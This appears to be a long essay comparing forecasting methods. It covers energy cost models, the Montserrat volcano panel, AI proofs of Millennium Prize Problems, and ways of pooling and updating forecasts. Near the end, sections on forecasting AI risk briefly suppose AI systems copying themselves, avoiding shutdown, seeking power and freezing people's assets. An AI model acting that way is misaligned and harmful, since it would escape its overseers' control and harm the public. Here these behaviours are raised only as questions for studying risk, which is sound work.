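People forecasting solar panel prices have past prices to work from and don't have to predict a rare event, but they may still have to predict prices lower than any before. They have used both experts and trend models to do this. Jing Meng and colleagues tested the two methods against each other in *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts* (2021).

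The trend models followed one of two rules. Under Moore's law, a technology's cost falls by a fixed percentage each year. Under Wright's law, it falls by a fixed percentage, the learning rate, each time the total amount ever built doubles. If the learning rate is *r*, the cost after *n* doublings is

starting cost × (1 − *r*)^*n*.

With a learning rate of 20%, building eight times as much (three doublings) cuts the cost to 0.8³, or 51%, of what it was.

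Meng's team gave four versions of these models only the data available in various past years, and compared their forecasts for 2019 with the actual costs. The team also checked forecasts that experts had made in surveys between 2007 and 2016 against actual costs. Both kinds of forecast existed for six energy technologies. The models' ranges, meant to contain the true cost 90% of the time, contained it much more often than the experts' ranges did. The models' median forecasts were also closer to the actual cost for five of the six technologies, according to CMCC's press release on the study, *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change*.

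Both methods forecast costs that were too high for five of the six technologies. Meng's team think this probably happened because government policies and market forces changed the whole energy sector, so the past rate of progress was no longer a good guide. They warn against concluding that models are better in general, because they could compare only six technologies over at most ten years, and those technologies influence one another. Experts may also be the only option for a new technology that has no cost data.

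Wind power shows how large the errors could be. In 2015 researchers surveyed wind experts, who gave a low-cost estimate that they thought had a 10% chance of being too high. Berkeley Lab's *Are We Underestimating the Potential for Wind Energy Cost Reductions* (2021) reports that by 2019 and 2020 actual costs were below even those estimates, both on land and at sea. The learning rate for wind power on land had been 35% to 46% over five years, two to four times the long-term rate, so a model that extrapolated the long-term trend would also have overestimated costs. Over two doublings of cumulative capacity, a 15% learning rate leaves the cost at 72% of its starting value, while a 40% rate leaves it at 36%.

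The 140 experts whom the researchers surveyed in 2020 forecast future costs half as high as experts had predicted five years earlier. Such a large revision can overshoot. Berkeley Lab listed low interest rates and cheap materials among the possible reasons for the fall in costs. Interest rates and material prices both rose sharply soon afterwards, and developers cancelled several large offshore projects. *Clean technology cost projections*, published in 2025, nonetheless reports that many projections are still too pessimistic, especially for solar panels and batteries.

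A newer approach asks experts to rate how complex a technology's design is and how much builders have to adapt it to each site, both of which they may be better at judging. *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies* describes a 2024 study in which Sievert and colleagues collected such ratings, then forecast a technology's cost from the learning rates of technologies with similar ratings. For solar panels, onshore wind turbines and solar power stations that use mirrors, the forecast ranges overlapped 83% to 100% with the actual costs. This test is a little too easy, because everyone involved already knew that solar panels had become very cheap.

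Of these cases, energy costs are the most similar to questions about AI benchmarks and METR's time horizons. In both fields, somebody measures progress regularly, a trend line is hard to beat as a forecast, and progress has often been faster than both the trend and the experts predicted. But participants in the 2022 tournament expected too much progress on hydrogen and carbon capture, so technology forecasts are not always too low. A time horizon is also less directly useful to a planner than the price of a wind farm, which is exactly what the planner needs to know.

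### The Montserrat volcano

The Soufrière Hills volcano on the Caribbean island of Montserrat erupted in July 1995 after about 400 quiet years. Most of the island's 12,000 people eventually left. In June 1997 an avalanche of hot gas and ash killed 19 people inside the exclusion zone, and the eruptions destroyed Plymouth, the main town.

Scientists in the region had bad memories of earlier crises. In 1902 an eruption on Martinique killed as many as 29,000 people, partly because the authorities put politics before safety. In 1976 the authorities on nearby Guadeloupe evacuated people for months, no major eruption came, and the scientists quarrelled in public. Aspinall (2006), in *Structured Elicitation of Expert Judgment for Probabilistic Hazard and Risk Assessment*, explains that this experience led him and a colleague to propose using Cooke's method in the next crisis. Montserrat was the first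 volcanic emergency in which the method was used.

In the first weeks the organisers hurriedly wrote seed questions, for example what share of the world's volcano deaths such avalanches had caused. Over the next ten years they scored more than 70 people, including local technicians whom a traditional team would probably have ignored. With the standard settings, the best scorer would have had 48,000 times the weight of the worst. Making the test less sensitive cut the ratio to 27 and made the weights easier for everyone involved to accept.

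From 1997, a panel of scientists met about every six months and estimated the probabilities of 10 to 30 events, usually over the next year. One question was whether the next significant development would be new lava. The panel's median was 34%, with a range from 6% to 66%. The organisers combined such forecasts with census data and computer models to estimate each resident's chance of dying. Aspinall and Wadge (2015), in *Risk assessment case history*, report that the panel had made 110 forecasts they could check, 75 of them about life-threatening events.

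They scored these with the Brier skill score, which is

1 − (forecast's Brier score / baseline's Brier score).

A perfect forecast scores 1, and a forecast scores below zero if it is worse than a baseline that assumes the forecaster knows only how often the event happens. In Aspinall's *Some Case Histories of Expert Elicitation* (2013), 84 of the 110 forecasts (76%) beat the baseline, including 61 of the 75 about life-threatening events. Aspinall and Wadge give the figure for life-threatening events as 83%, but 61 of 75 is 81%.

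These percentages may overstate the panel's skill. If an event happens 20% of the time, the baseline's Brier score is 0.2 × 0.8, or 0.16. Someone who always answered 20% would score 0.04 each time the event did not happen. If Aspinall scored each forecast separately against 0.16, that person would beat the baseline 80% of the time with no knowledge of the volcano. An average skill score would be a better test. The forecasts were also related, since they all concerned one volcano, and the people who graded the panel had helped to run it.

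Other evidence is more persuasive. By 2015 no event had surprised the scientists or been larger than the worst they had considered. The volcano had killed nobody since June 1997, although several flows had travelled far enough that they could easily have injured or killed people if officials had not restricted access. Some of the failed forecasts were about life-threatening events, which Aspinall took as a sign that the panel had been cautious.

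Feedback helped the scientists, who usually learned within a year whether their forecasts had come true. They treated each set of forecasts as valid only until the next significant event, when they had to reconsider it. Three times in about a year, they estimated the probabilities on an early diagram of possible eruptions. The organisers also kept their method the same from 1997 onwards, so a change in the estimated risk reflected a change in the volcano or in the scientists' view of it. No similar panel worked without feedback, so nobody can tell how much the repetition improved the forecasts, but it did produce enough of them to score.

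The reference class for this volcano was misleading about how long the eruption would last. In 1997 the scientists knew that 167 past eruptions of the same type had lasted five years on average, but lava kept emerging at Soufrière Hills, with long pauses, until February 2010. The committee was still meeting in November 2025, when activity was low but earthquakes remained more frequent than before 2019, according to Discover Montserrat's *Preliminary Statement on the Soufrière Hills Volcano from SAC 30* (2025).

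The hardest question in 1997 was the chance of an explosion 250 times larger than any so far. Eruptions of that size happen about once every 25 years among the world's roughly 1,500 volcanoes, or once every 37,500 years per volcano. Many of the scientists thought this volcano was the wrong type to produce one, but would not rule it out. Because no such explosion has happened there, this is the forecast on which the panel's good record has the least bearing, and the one most like a forecast of AI catastrophe.

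Cooke's method did badly on a medical question that Aspinall also describes. In 2009 researchers had linked a virus called XMRV to chronic fatigue syndrome, and health officials feared that it might spread through donated blood. A panel of leading specialists answered 15 usable seed questions, and their weighted estimate was that 1 in 126 people worldwide carried the virus. Other laboratories then showed that XMRV had come from contaminated samples and was not infecting people. The panel's range ran from 1 in 452,300 to 1 in 1.2, but every answer in it implied that the infection existed. Weights from seed questions can't correct an assumption that all the experts share.

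### Feedback, change and stakes

| Who made the estimates | When they could learn from outcomes | Did the thing they were forecasting change? | Stake in the answer | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shuttle managers | After every flight | Little, apart from repairs after losses | High, since funding depended on confidence | About 1,500 times too low |
| Shuttle engineers | After every flight | Little, apart from repairs after losses | Lower | 1.5 times too low |
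| Reactor Safety Study | Over decades | Yes, in design, rules and training | High for the AEC, which wanted a low figure | Probably three to five times too low |
| Energy experts | Every year, as new costs appeared | Yes, in policy and markets | Varied | Costs too high for five of six technologies |
| Montserrat scientists | Usually within a year | Little | Low | Beat a simple baseline in 76% of forecasts |

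These cases differ in too many ways for a comparison between them to show which difference mattered most. Comparisons within a case are more informative. Shuttle managers and engineers had seen the same flights, so neither slow feedback nor a changing world can explain why their estimates differed a thousandfold. The managers' stake in the answer could explain the gap, but so could their distance from the hardware. Feynman left open whether they were protecting NASA's funding or sincerely believed their figure because they didn't talk to their engineers.

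In the energy study, experts and trend models both underestimated progress. Both faced the same upheaval in policy and markets, which probably explains most of that shared error. It doesn't explain why outcomes fell outside the experts' ranges more often than the models'. The experts' forecasts for 2030 also generally have narrower ranges than the models' do, which suggests that the experts are still overconfident.

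Members of the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel get feedback on their short-range forecasts about as quickly as the Montserrat scientists did, but AI has been changing more like the energy sector than like a volcano. Estimates of AI catastrophe share the worst problems of the reactor case, because there are no outcomes to learn from and the systems change every few months. Many of the people who make these estimates also have a stake in the answer, because they work for AI companies or for organisations that campaign about the danger.

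On Montserrat, the committee that estimated the long-term risk was separate from the observatory that monitored the volcano daily, though it relied on the observatory's data. Aspinall and Wadge call this arrangement unusual but think it worked well because the committee brought independent expertise. NASA's engineers reported to the managers whose figures they contradicted.

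## One question, several methods: when AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem

In 2025, forecasters used several methods to predict when AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems, though their exact questions differed slightly. AI solved two of the problems in 2026, so the methods can now be compared on a single case.

The Clay Mathematics Institute announced the seven problems in Paris on 24 May 2000, offering $1 million for each and setting no time limit.

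| Problem | Roughly what it asks | Dates from |
|---|---|---|
| Navier–Stokes | Can the equations for flowing liquids and gases break down? | 1822 |
| Riemann hypothesis | Do the prime numbers follow a precise pattern that Bernhard Riemann described? | 1859 |
| Poincaré conjecture | Is every finite three-dimensional space without holes a sphere in disguise? | 1904 |
| Hodge conjecture | Which shapes inside certain spaces can polynomial equations describe? | 1950 |
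| Yang–Mills and the mass gap | Is the theory behind the strong nuclear force mathematically sound, and must its particles have mass? | 1954 |
| Birch and Swinnerton-Dyer conjecture | How many solutions in fractions do certain cubic equations have? | 1960s |
| P versus NP | Can a computer quickly solve every problem whose answers it can quickly check? | 1971 |

Before AI, people had solved only one of the Millennium Prize Problems, the Poincaré conjecture. Grigori Perelman began posting his proof online in 2002. The institute awarded him the prize in 2010, more than seven years later, and he did not accept the money, according to Naru News' *What are the Millennium Prize Problems?* (2026).

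### Counting past solutions

From 2000 to 2025, six problems stayed open for 25 years each and the Poincaré conjecture for about three. That makes about 153 problem-years with one solution. The six remaining problems had 30 problem-years ahead of them from 2026 to 2030, so at the same rate the chance that somebody would solve at least one was

1 − (152/153)³⁰ = 18%.

Laplace's rule, which adds an imaginary success, gives 30%.

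The count starts in 2000 only because Clay published its list then. Counting instead from when each problem was posed until 2025, or until 2002 for the Poincaré conjecture, gives about 730 problem-years, or roughly a century per problem. One solution in 730 problem-years implies a chance of about 4% for the same five years. But this estimate is biased downwards, because Clay chose only problems that were still unsolved in 2000. The 18% is therefore the better estimate, although it rests on a single solution.

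### The expert panel and Metaculus

In 2025, the LEAP panel forecast the chance that AI would "solve or substantially assist in solving" a Millennium problem by 2027, 2030 and 2040. AI's help counts if five mathematicians from the problem's field would agree that its contribution was original, important and probably impossible without AI. Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts* gives median forecasts for 2030 of 20.4% among experts and 20.5% among superforecasters. The median expert forecast for 2040 was 60%.

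In November 2025, the median Metaculus forecast for when anyone would next solve a Millennium Prize Problem was September 2031. Forecasters gave a 38% chance that AI would be the solver, on the question *Will the next Millennium Prize Problem be solved by AI?* (isinlor, 2020). Their median dates for particular problems were much later: May 2052 for Yang–Mills, December 2059 for the Riemann hypothesis and September 2072 for P versus NP.

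Metaculus' *When will an AI system, operating independently, solve or determine the undecidability* (2024) was a stricter question, which required an AI system to work independently and a peer-reviewed journal to publish its proof. The median forecast moved from June 2035 in November 2025 to December 2035 in June 2026, when forecasters gave a 26.5% chance of success before 2030. About three months later, AI solved its first Millennium problem. Only 17 people had forecast on this question, so one or two of them could have moved the median.

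### How one superforecaster reached his numbers

Dan Mayland, a superforecaster who co-authored the LEAP study, explained his forecast in an interview with the Forecasting Research Institute. He first allowed for the possibility that people might interpret "substantially assist" more or less generously. He then looked up what counts as solved. LEAP relies on the Clay Institute's verdict, and the institute considers a proof only after a suitable journal or similar outlet has published it, at least two years have passed, and mathematicians generally accept it.

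The two-year wait almost ruled out 2027, because somebody would have had to publish a solution by the end of 2025. Mayland put the chance of that at 2%.

For the later dates, he considered the base rate and rejected a rate of one solution every 25 years. The problems had existed for about a century on average and people had solved only one, which he called "not exactly rapid progress". He was unsure how much AI's benchmark scores mattered. The hardest FrontierMath questions seemed closer to a Millennium problem than Olympiad questions did, but Millennium problems had needed deep thought over very long periods. He also noted Moravec's paradox, the observation that tasks hard for people are often easy for machines, and the reverse. A problem that people had failed to solve for a century might therefore be less difficult for AI than it looked.

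A statement by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, influenced Mayland's forecast most. Hassabis said in early 2025 that the company might be a year and a half away from solving a Millennium problem, which press reports later suggested was Navier–Stokes. Mayland had to decide whether Hassabis's statement was a serious estimate or hype, and gave it considerable weight. His forecast for 2040 also reflected his view that there was a good chance AI would be extremely powerful by then.

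Finally, he imagined that his forecast had failed and asked why. He might have overestimated how hard the problems were for AI or believed too much of the hype. He thought the first was more likely, because DeepMind was already using its systems on the problem and those systems would not get worse. He settled on 40% for 2030 and 80% for 2040.

Mayland's 2030 forecast was about twice the panel's medians. He guessed that others had not seen Hassabis's statement, or that Clay's rules had lowered their forecasts, which he thought could be fair.

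The rules lower the base rate because a proof must be published by the end of 2028 for Clay to accept it by the end of 2030. That leaves three years instead of five, which cuts the base rate from 18% to 11%. If AI had a 38% chance of providing the solution, as Metaculus forecasters thought, the base rate for LEAP's question was only about 4%. In forecasting 20%, the panel was therefore already assuming that AI would make mathematics move much faster than before.

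### What happened in 2026

On 8 September, OpenAI announced that 10,000 AI agents had solved the Navier–Stokes problem. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) explains that the agents found a case in which a solution "blows up", meaning that the equations break down. Clay's rules accept a proof either that this can happen or that it cannot. OpenAI had the proof checked in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer verify every logical step.

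On 6 October, OpenAI released 722 more mathematical manuscripts. 机器之心's *翻完OpenAI的722篇数学手稿，我们挑出了最重的30道名题* (2026), a Chinese guide to the release, lists partial results on the Birch and Swinnerton-Dyer conjecture and a weaker version of the Riemann hypothesis. Riemann conjectured that the zeros of a certain function, apart from some trivial ones, all lie on one vertical line. OpenAI's model proved that none lie beyond a second line further to the right, which mathematicians had failed to do for more than a century.

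On 26 October, OpenAI released a computer-checked proof of half of the Yang–Mills problem, showing that the theory is mathematically well defined. Five outside experts accepted the proof in November. The other half, the mass gap, was still open in late November.

On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. Howlett (2026) had reported on 12 August, in *No, Anthropic's AI didn't just solve math's hardest problem*, that Claude could not prove the hypothesis but had made significant progress on a related problem. Alpöge's timeline starts with an OpenAI result from 6 October and ends on 16 November, so the final stage of the work took about six weeks.

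The proof is 17 million lines of Lean code. TechSpot's *Math's biggest open problem may have fallen to AI* (2026) reports that the two organisations that maintain Lean and its mathematical library verified it within a day and said they had "full confidence" in it.

### Did forecasters have Riemann at 2035 a week earlier?

After the proof was announced, Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote that one week earlier forecasters had still expected the Riemann hypothesis to be solved in 2035. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, supports this claim by reproducing the Metaculus forecast from just before the announcement. As recently as July, that forecast had been in the 2040s.

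Mowshowitz adds that many people on Metaculus don't keep their forecasts up to date, so the crowd probably expected a date somewhat earlier than 2035, though he thinks still nowhere near 2026. Other informed people's forecasts were no more accurate. TechSpot reports that the mathematician Terence Tao called OpenAI's October result the biggest advance on the subject in 50 years and predicted that people and AI together might prove the full hypothesis by 2050.

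AI forecasters could miss it too. Mowshowitz describes a forecast in which Claude gave the proof a 0.05% chance of arriving within a 40-day window and called anything above 0.5% badly miscalibrated. Even the crowd's median of 2035 implies a chance of nearly 1% in 40 days, if the chance is the same each day, which is well above what Claude considered reasonable. Claude later said its main mistake was not asking why somebody would pose the question at that moment.

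### Why LEAP's question is still open

AI has solved two Millennium problems, but LEAP's question can't resolve until the Clay Mathematics Institute accepts a solution. The institute's *Millennium Prize Description and Rules*, approved by its board in 2018, sets out the steps for acceptance.

1. A refereed mathematics publication of worldwide repute publishes the solution. The institute may relax its conditions for the outlet if experts advise that the solution is probably correct.
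2. The solution survives at least two years of rigorous examination and gains general acceptance among mathematicians. The institute can judge acceptance by the articles, conferences and awards that discuss or recognise the work.
3. The institute decides whether the solution merits detailed consideration. If so, it appoints a committee of at least three people, two of them experts in the field.
4. The institute decides whether to award a prize, and to whom.

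Even if a journal published the Navier–Stokes proof at the end of 2027, the two-year wait would last until the end of 2029, leaving one year for the other steps before LEAP's 2030 deadline. The institute's *Navier-Stokes Announcement* (2026) called the process "deliberately unhurried", and its *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026), dated 4 December, defended that approach after the Riemann proof.

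General acceptance may be the harder condition for the Riemann proof to meet. The December statement ties acceptance to human understanding, and nobody yet understands the whole argument. Claude's explanation in ordinary language is more than 250,000 pages long, and Alpöge called it unreadable. The Association for Human Mathematics' *AHM Statement on the Announced Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) objects that no human can take responsibility for such a document. Several independent programs have checked the steps, so the objection is not evidence of an error. Still, the institute could reasonably wait for a version that mathematicians can follow.

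Disputes over credit could cause further delay. Under its rules, the institute must consider whether a solution depends crucially on earlier published insights, and may award no prize if it can't settle who deserves one. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, notes that Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University announced a stronger Navier–Stokes result than OpenAI's on the day of the Riemann proof. Forshaw (2026), in *What does AI's proof of the Riemann hypothesis mean for mathematics?*, reports that the institute's president, Martin Bridson, has said that the rules date from a "pre-AI era" and that the institute has not decided about the Riemann prize. The institute can change its own rules, so it could also move faster than they suggest.

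The answer for 2027 will almost certainly be no. If so, Mayland's 2% will get a nearly perfect Brier score of 0.0004. Someone who foresaw the 2026 proofs but gave 90% because they hadn't read the rules would score 0.81. A good score on this part of the question is therefore evidence of careful reading, but very weak evidence of skill at forecasting AI.

### When the process changes

djbinder (2026), in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, ranked open problems by how often papers mention them, and found that 32 of the top 100 had been resolved in the previous six months. That is more than from 1992 to 2025 combined, and the earlier record for one year was four. A forecaster who relied on those 34 years would have expected less than half a resolution in six months. Even one who assumed that every year would match the record would have expected two.

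djbinder also tested whether AI is mainly good at finding counterexamples, which might have made the count a poor guide to harder work. Among the top 300 problems, counterexamples made up a fifth of AI's results and a quarter of those that people had found over the past decade.

The old rate depended on how many specialists chose to work on a problem and how long they could keep at it. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, describe a very different process behind the October release. OpenAI gave a model about 4,000 open problems, and it produced results on 372. OpenAI counts 63% of those results as full solutions, which is about 6% of all the problems tried. Leech and colleagues estimate very roughly that each result cost $100 to $1,000 in computation. A year of this process contains far more attempts than a year of human mathematics, so a problem-year no longer represents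 the same amount of work. Counting trials by research effort instead of by years, as Davidson proposes, would have accounted for part of the change, but only if the forecaster could predict how much effort AI would add.

The new record is also a poor guide, because it is short and AI probably solved the problems best suited to its methods first. AI solved two of the six problems in less than three months, and at that pace it would solve the other four by the middle of 2027. Mowshowitz reports that traders raised the price of a bet on somebody resolving P versus NP before 2028 from 5% to more than 50% within a week of the Riemann proof. He thinks 5% had been too low and the jump was an overreaction.

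### Which forecast came nearest

Hassabis came closest on the date. In early 2025 he said DeepMind "might" be a year and a half from solving a Millennium problem, which pointed to the middle of 2026. AI solved Navier–Stokes, the problem he reportedly had in mind, that September, but the solver was OpenAI rather than DeepMind. Because he said only "might", his forecast would have been hard to call wrong if nothing had happened.

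Among the forecasters who gave probabilities, the ranking depends on whether Clay accepts an AI solution by the end of 2030.

| Forecast for 2030 | Probability | Brier score if Clay accepts one | Brier score if it does not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate since 2000, adjusted for Clay's rules and AI's share | 4% | 0.92 | 0.002 |
| LEAP medians | 20% | 0.64 | 0.04 |
| Mayland | 40% | 0.36 | 0.16 |

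Mayland's forecast was the closest on what AI could do, because he gave weight to details of the case, especially a statement from someone with inside knowledge of the work. But if the institute takes until 2031 to give its verdict, he will get a worse score than the panel. The Metaculus median of September 2031 for the next solution may also look good on any question that depends on that verdict, even though mathematicians had the proof five years earlier.

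This case is strong evidence against assuming a constant rate of solutions. If each of the six problems had a 1 in 153 chance of being solved in 2026, the chance that two or more would be solved was about 1 in 1,600. The case is weak evidence about who forecasts better, because an acceptance by 2030 would be only twice as probable under Mayland's forecast as under the panel's, and events with a 20% chance are not rare.

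It is also weak evidence for trusting insiders. Geoffrey Hinton, for example, was wrong about radiologists. A fair test would score every dated prediction company leaders have made about their own laboratories.

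## Ways of combining the methods

Dan Mayland combined a base rate, the Clay Institute's rules and Demis Hassabis's statement in his head to reach his 40% forecast, so nobody can tell exactly how much each one counted. Forecasters can also combine evidence by explicit rules. These let other people see which input the answer depends on, though they don't improve the inputs.

### Updating a base rate

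Bayes' rule tells a forecaster how far to move a starting probability, or prior, when evidence arrives. It is simplest in odds, where a 4% chance is 4 to 96, or 1 to 24:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio.

The likelihood ratio is the chance of seeing the evidence if the event is coming, divided by the chance of seeing it if the event is not coming.

Suppose a forecaster gives human-level AI a 4% chance of arriving by 2036, roughly Davidson's central estimate with calendar years as trials. She then learns that AI has solved a Millennium Prize Problem. She judges that this had a 50% chance of happening by now if human-level AI will arrive by 2036, and a 10% chance if it won't. The first chance is five times the second, so she multiplies her original odds of 1 to 24 by 5. The new odds are 5 to 24, or a probability of about 17%.

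The formula is exact, but the ratio is a judgement, so two people who agree on the base rate and the news can still reach very different forecasts. Someone who thinks AI would have had a 40% chance of solving the problem even if human-level AI were far off gets a ratio of 1.25, and moves only from 4% to 5%. With a ratio of 20, the forecast would rise from 4% to 45%.

### Counting the same evidence twice

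The 17% is right only if the forecaster would have chosen 4% without knowing about recent AI progress. Suppose she would otherwise have said 1%, but raised it because a story of rapid progress impressed her. Updating 1% with a ratio of 5 gives 4.8%, so her 4% already includes the evidence. Applying the ratio again to 4.8% gives 20%. This double counting is hard to see because she made the first update before she wrote anything down.

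Double counting also happens when two pieces of evidence have a common cause. If the forecaster gives the Riemann proof a ratio of 5 as well, the two ratios multiply to 25 and her 4% becomes 51%. But she has to estimate the second ratio given that she already knows about Navier–Stokes, which makes another major proof much less surprising. If the Riemann proof then has a 90% chance with human-level AI on the way and a 60% chance without it, its ratio is only 1.5, and the final figure is 24%. A forecaster who updates separately on time horizons, coding benchmarks and mathematics scores risks the same error, since the same general advances raised all three.

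### Pooling people's forecasts

If three people give an event probabilities of 2%, 20% and 60%, the mean is 27% and the median is 20%. A third method, the geometric mean of odds, converts the forecasts to odds (0.0204, 0.25 and 1.5), multiplies them, takes the cube root and converts the result back to a probability, which gives 16%. If the most sceptical person lowered their forecast further, the median would stay the same and the mean would fall by less than one percentage point, but the geometric mean of odds could fall close to zero.

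| Method | Forecasts of 2%, 20%, 60% | Forecasts of 0.02%, 20%, 60% |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 27% | 27% |
| Median | 20% | 20% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 16% | 4% |

The mean depends mostly on the highest forecast, while a single forecast very close to zero can pull down the geometric mean. The median does not depend on how extreme the highest and lowest forecasts are.

An advantage of the geometric mean of odds is that it gives the same answer whether people pool their forecasts before or after updating by the same likelihood ratio. Suppose all three people learn something with a likelihood ratio of 5. Their forecasts become 9%, 56% and 88%, with a mean of 51%, but updating the original mean of 27% gives 65%. The geometric mean of odds gives 50% either way.

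The arithmetic mean is still the right choice for someone who thinks one of the three forecasters is correct but has no idea which. The geometric mean makes more sense if all three make independent errors in reading similar evidence. Organisers can also give some forecasters more weight, as Cooke's method and Metaculus's performance-weighted forecast do.

### Extremising

A common way to extremise a pooled forecast (push it away from 50%) is to raise its odds to the power 1.5, which moves the 16% above to 8%. This improves the forecast if the three people have different evidence, but makes it worse if they have all read the same reports.

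Extremising can move the forecast of a rare event in the wrong direction. Suppose three people all start from a base rate of 10%, and each finds evidence that raises their forecast to 30%. If their evidence is independent, the combined forecast should be 86%. If they all found the same evidence, it should stay at 30%. Extremising with a power of 1.5 gives 22%, which is too low in both cases, because it pushes the forecast away from 50% and so back towards the base rate. Forecasters of unprecedented events should therefore ask what base rate the group started from before extremising.

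### The Good Judgment Project

The best experimental evidence on how to combine forecasters comes from the Good Judgment Project, which Barbara Mellers, Philip Tetlock and Don Moore led. It competed in a forecasting tournament that IARPA, a US intelligence research agency, ran from 2011 to 2015. The project randomly assigned thousands of volunteers to different conditions and scored their forecasts on geopolitical questions.

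- **Training.** Some volunteers took a course of about an hour on reference classes, averaging estimates and avoiding common biases. Their Brier scores were 6% to 11% better than those of untrained volunteers in each of the four years.
- **Teams.** Volunteers who worked in online teams were about 23% more accurate in the first year than those who worked alone.
- **Selection.** The project put the top 2% of each year's forecasters, the superforecasters, into teams together, and they kept their lead. This step wasn't random, so the data can't fully separate their ability from the benefit of good teammates.
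- **Aggregation.** The project's formulas gave more weight to recent forecasts and to people with good records, and then extremised the result. In a comparison on 261 questions, a prediction market beat the simple average of people's forecasts, but teams' forecasts beat the market after this treatment.

The tournament's questions were mostly about topics such as elections, treaties and conflicts, and usually resolved within a year. The results are strong evidence that training, teamwork and weighting help on such questions. They don't show how much any of these helps when nobody on the team has seen a similar event or will get feedback.

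### Averaging over models

Forecasters can combine methods as well as people's forecasts. They give each model a weight, average the models' forecasts, and then shift the weights towards whichever models best predicted what happened. For example, suppose the question is whether AI will do most of the research at a leading AI company by the end of 2030. If time horizons pass some high level a year from now, forecasters would give more weight to the models that had assigned this a higher probability.

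| Model | Weight | Forecast for 2030 | Chance it gave the observation | New weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant yearly rate | 50% | 5% | 10% | 14% |
| Extended trend | 30% | 40% | 50% | 42% |
| Fast causal story | 20% | 80% | 80% | 44% |

The average forecast starts at 30%. Each model's new weight is its old weight times the probability of the observation under that model, divided by the sum of these products across all models. The average then rises to 53%, although each model's own forecast stays the same.

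Updating each model's weight by how well it predicts events keeps a sparse base rate in the calculation without letting it dominate after events have contradicted it. However, a model can gain weight by predicting time horizons well and still be wrong about research, which may need skills that the tests don't measure. Two models can also share an assumption. If the trend and the story both rely on METR's data, half the starting weight depends on METR's tests. The method also can't give weight to a model that nobody thought of.

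### Conditional trees

Updating works best when forecasters say in advance which events would change their minds. *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) describes a method the Forecasting Research Institute developed between May 2022 and October 2023 to find such events. A conditional tree is a diagram of events in which the number on each link shows how much one event would raise or lower the chance of the next.

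The researchers interviewed 21 experts on AI and existential risk, and three superforecasters, for about an hour each. Interviewees first estimated the chance that AI would reduce the human population below 5,000 before 2100. They then named events, usually for three successive dates, that were each at least 10% likely and would substantially change that estimate. The researchers turned the answers into 75 questions with resolution criteria. Eight superforecasters estimated how likely each event was, and how likely extinction would be if the event did or didn't happen.

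The institute ranks questions by value of information, which measures how much the answer would change a forecast on average. Suppose someone gives extinction a 5% chance, and a serious warning sign has a 20% chance of appearing by 2030. Its appearance would raise her estimate to 15%, and its absence would lower it to 2.5%. These numbers are consistent, because 0.2 × 15% + 0.8 × 2.5% is 5%. Measured by expected Brier scores, learning whether the sign appears would remove about 5% of her uncertainty. Learning whether a one in 1,000 event happens would remove about 0.4%, even if the event would raise her estimate to 50%.

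By the institute's own measure, the most informative question was about AI causing large-scale deaths followed by an ineffective response. It would remove 6.3% of the superforecasters' uncertainty. The second-best question, at 3.6%, was about AI systems shutting people out of ordinary life, for example by freezing the assets of at least 1% of a country's population for over a year. The best of ten popular AI questions from existing forecasting platforms scored 0.28%. Among questions resolving by 2030, the interview questions were on average nine times as informative as the platforms' questions, a statistically significant difference.

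The comparison shows that popular questions are a poor guide to long-run risk, but even the best new question removes only about 6% of the uncertainty. The ratings also come from eight people, who made some of the forecasts in under a minute. People may not change their minds as much as they predict, and the institute can't begin to check that until the questions resolve in 2030.

### An adversarial collaboration

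In April and May 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute applied the same idea to a dispute about AI risk, using an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes two groups of 11. The sceptics were nine superforecasters and two domain experts. The concerned group was made up of experts recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and by the wider effective altruism community.

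Over eight weeks, the participants read background material, debated online and on video calls, and looked for cruxes, meaning questions whose answers would change their views. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

| Median forecast | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
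| The same, at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| AI better than people at over 95% of economically relevant work by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| Severe harm from AI within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |
| Year when AI replaces people as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |

Many participants said that something other than the project's arguments had changed their forecasts. Each group could summarise the other's case well, so misunderstanding was not the main problem. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* surveyed researchers who had taken part in such projects, and only about 34% clearly reported that beliefs had shifted.

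One of the best cruxes was whether METR or a similar group would find by 2030 that AI had dangerous abilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. On average, the participants expected the answer to close only about 5% of the gap between the two groups. The concerned group's main cruxes were about whether researchers could make AI systems reliably pursue the goals people intend, while the sceptics' were about lethal technologies and demonstrations of AI seeking power. Both groups said they would care a great deal whether their own peers changed their minds.

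The institute doesn't know how strongly the cruxes are correlated, so it can't simply add up the updates that participants said they would make for each one. For example, an AI that avoids shutdown is probably also more likely to copy itself.

A commenter on the institute's summary argued that sceptics can point to the lack of precedent, while anyone who expects a break with the past has to explain why, which takes more steps. Another agreed that this was probably the explanation, but replied that if a complicated argument can't bring smart people with good forecasting records close to its conclusion, it is probably wrong. The superforecasters' record on AI weakens that reply, because they underestimated its progress more than the experts did in the 2022 tournament.

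Pooling doesn't settle the matter either. The mean of the two final medians is 10%, while the geometric mean of their odds gives 1.7%, a sixfold difference that comes only from the choice of formula.

### AI systems as forecasters

AI systems could make many of these combinations quick to carry out. A language model can estimate hundreds of conditional probabilities in the time a person takes to estimate one, so the accuracy of its estimates matters.

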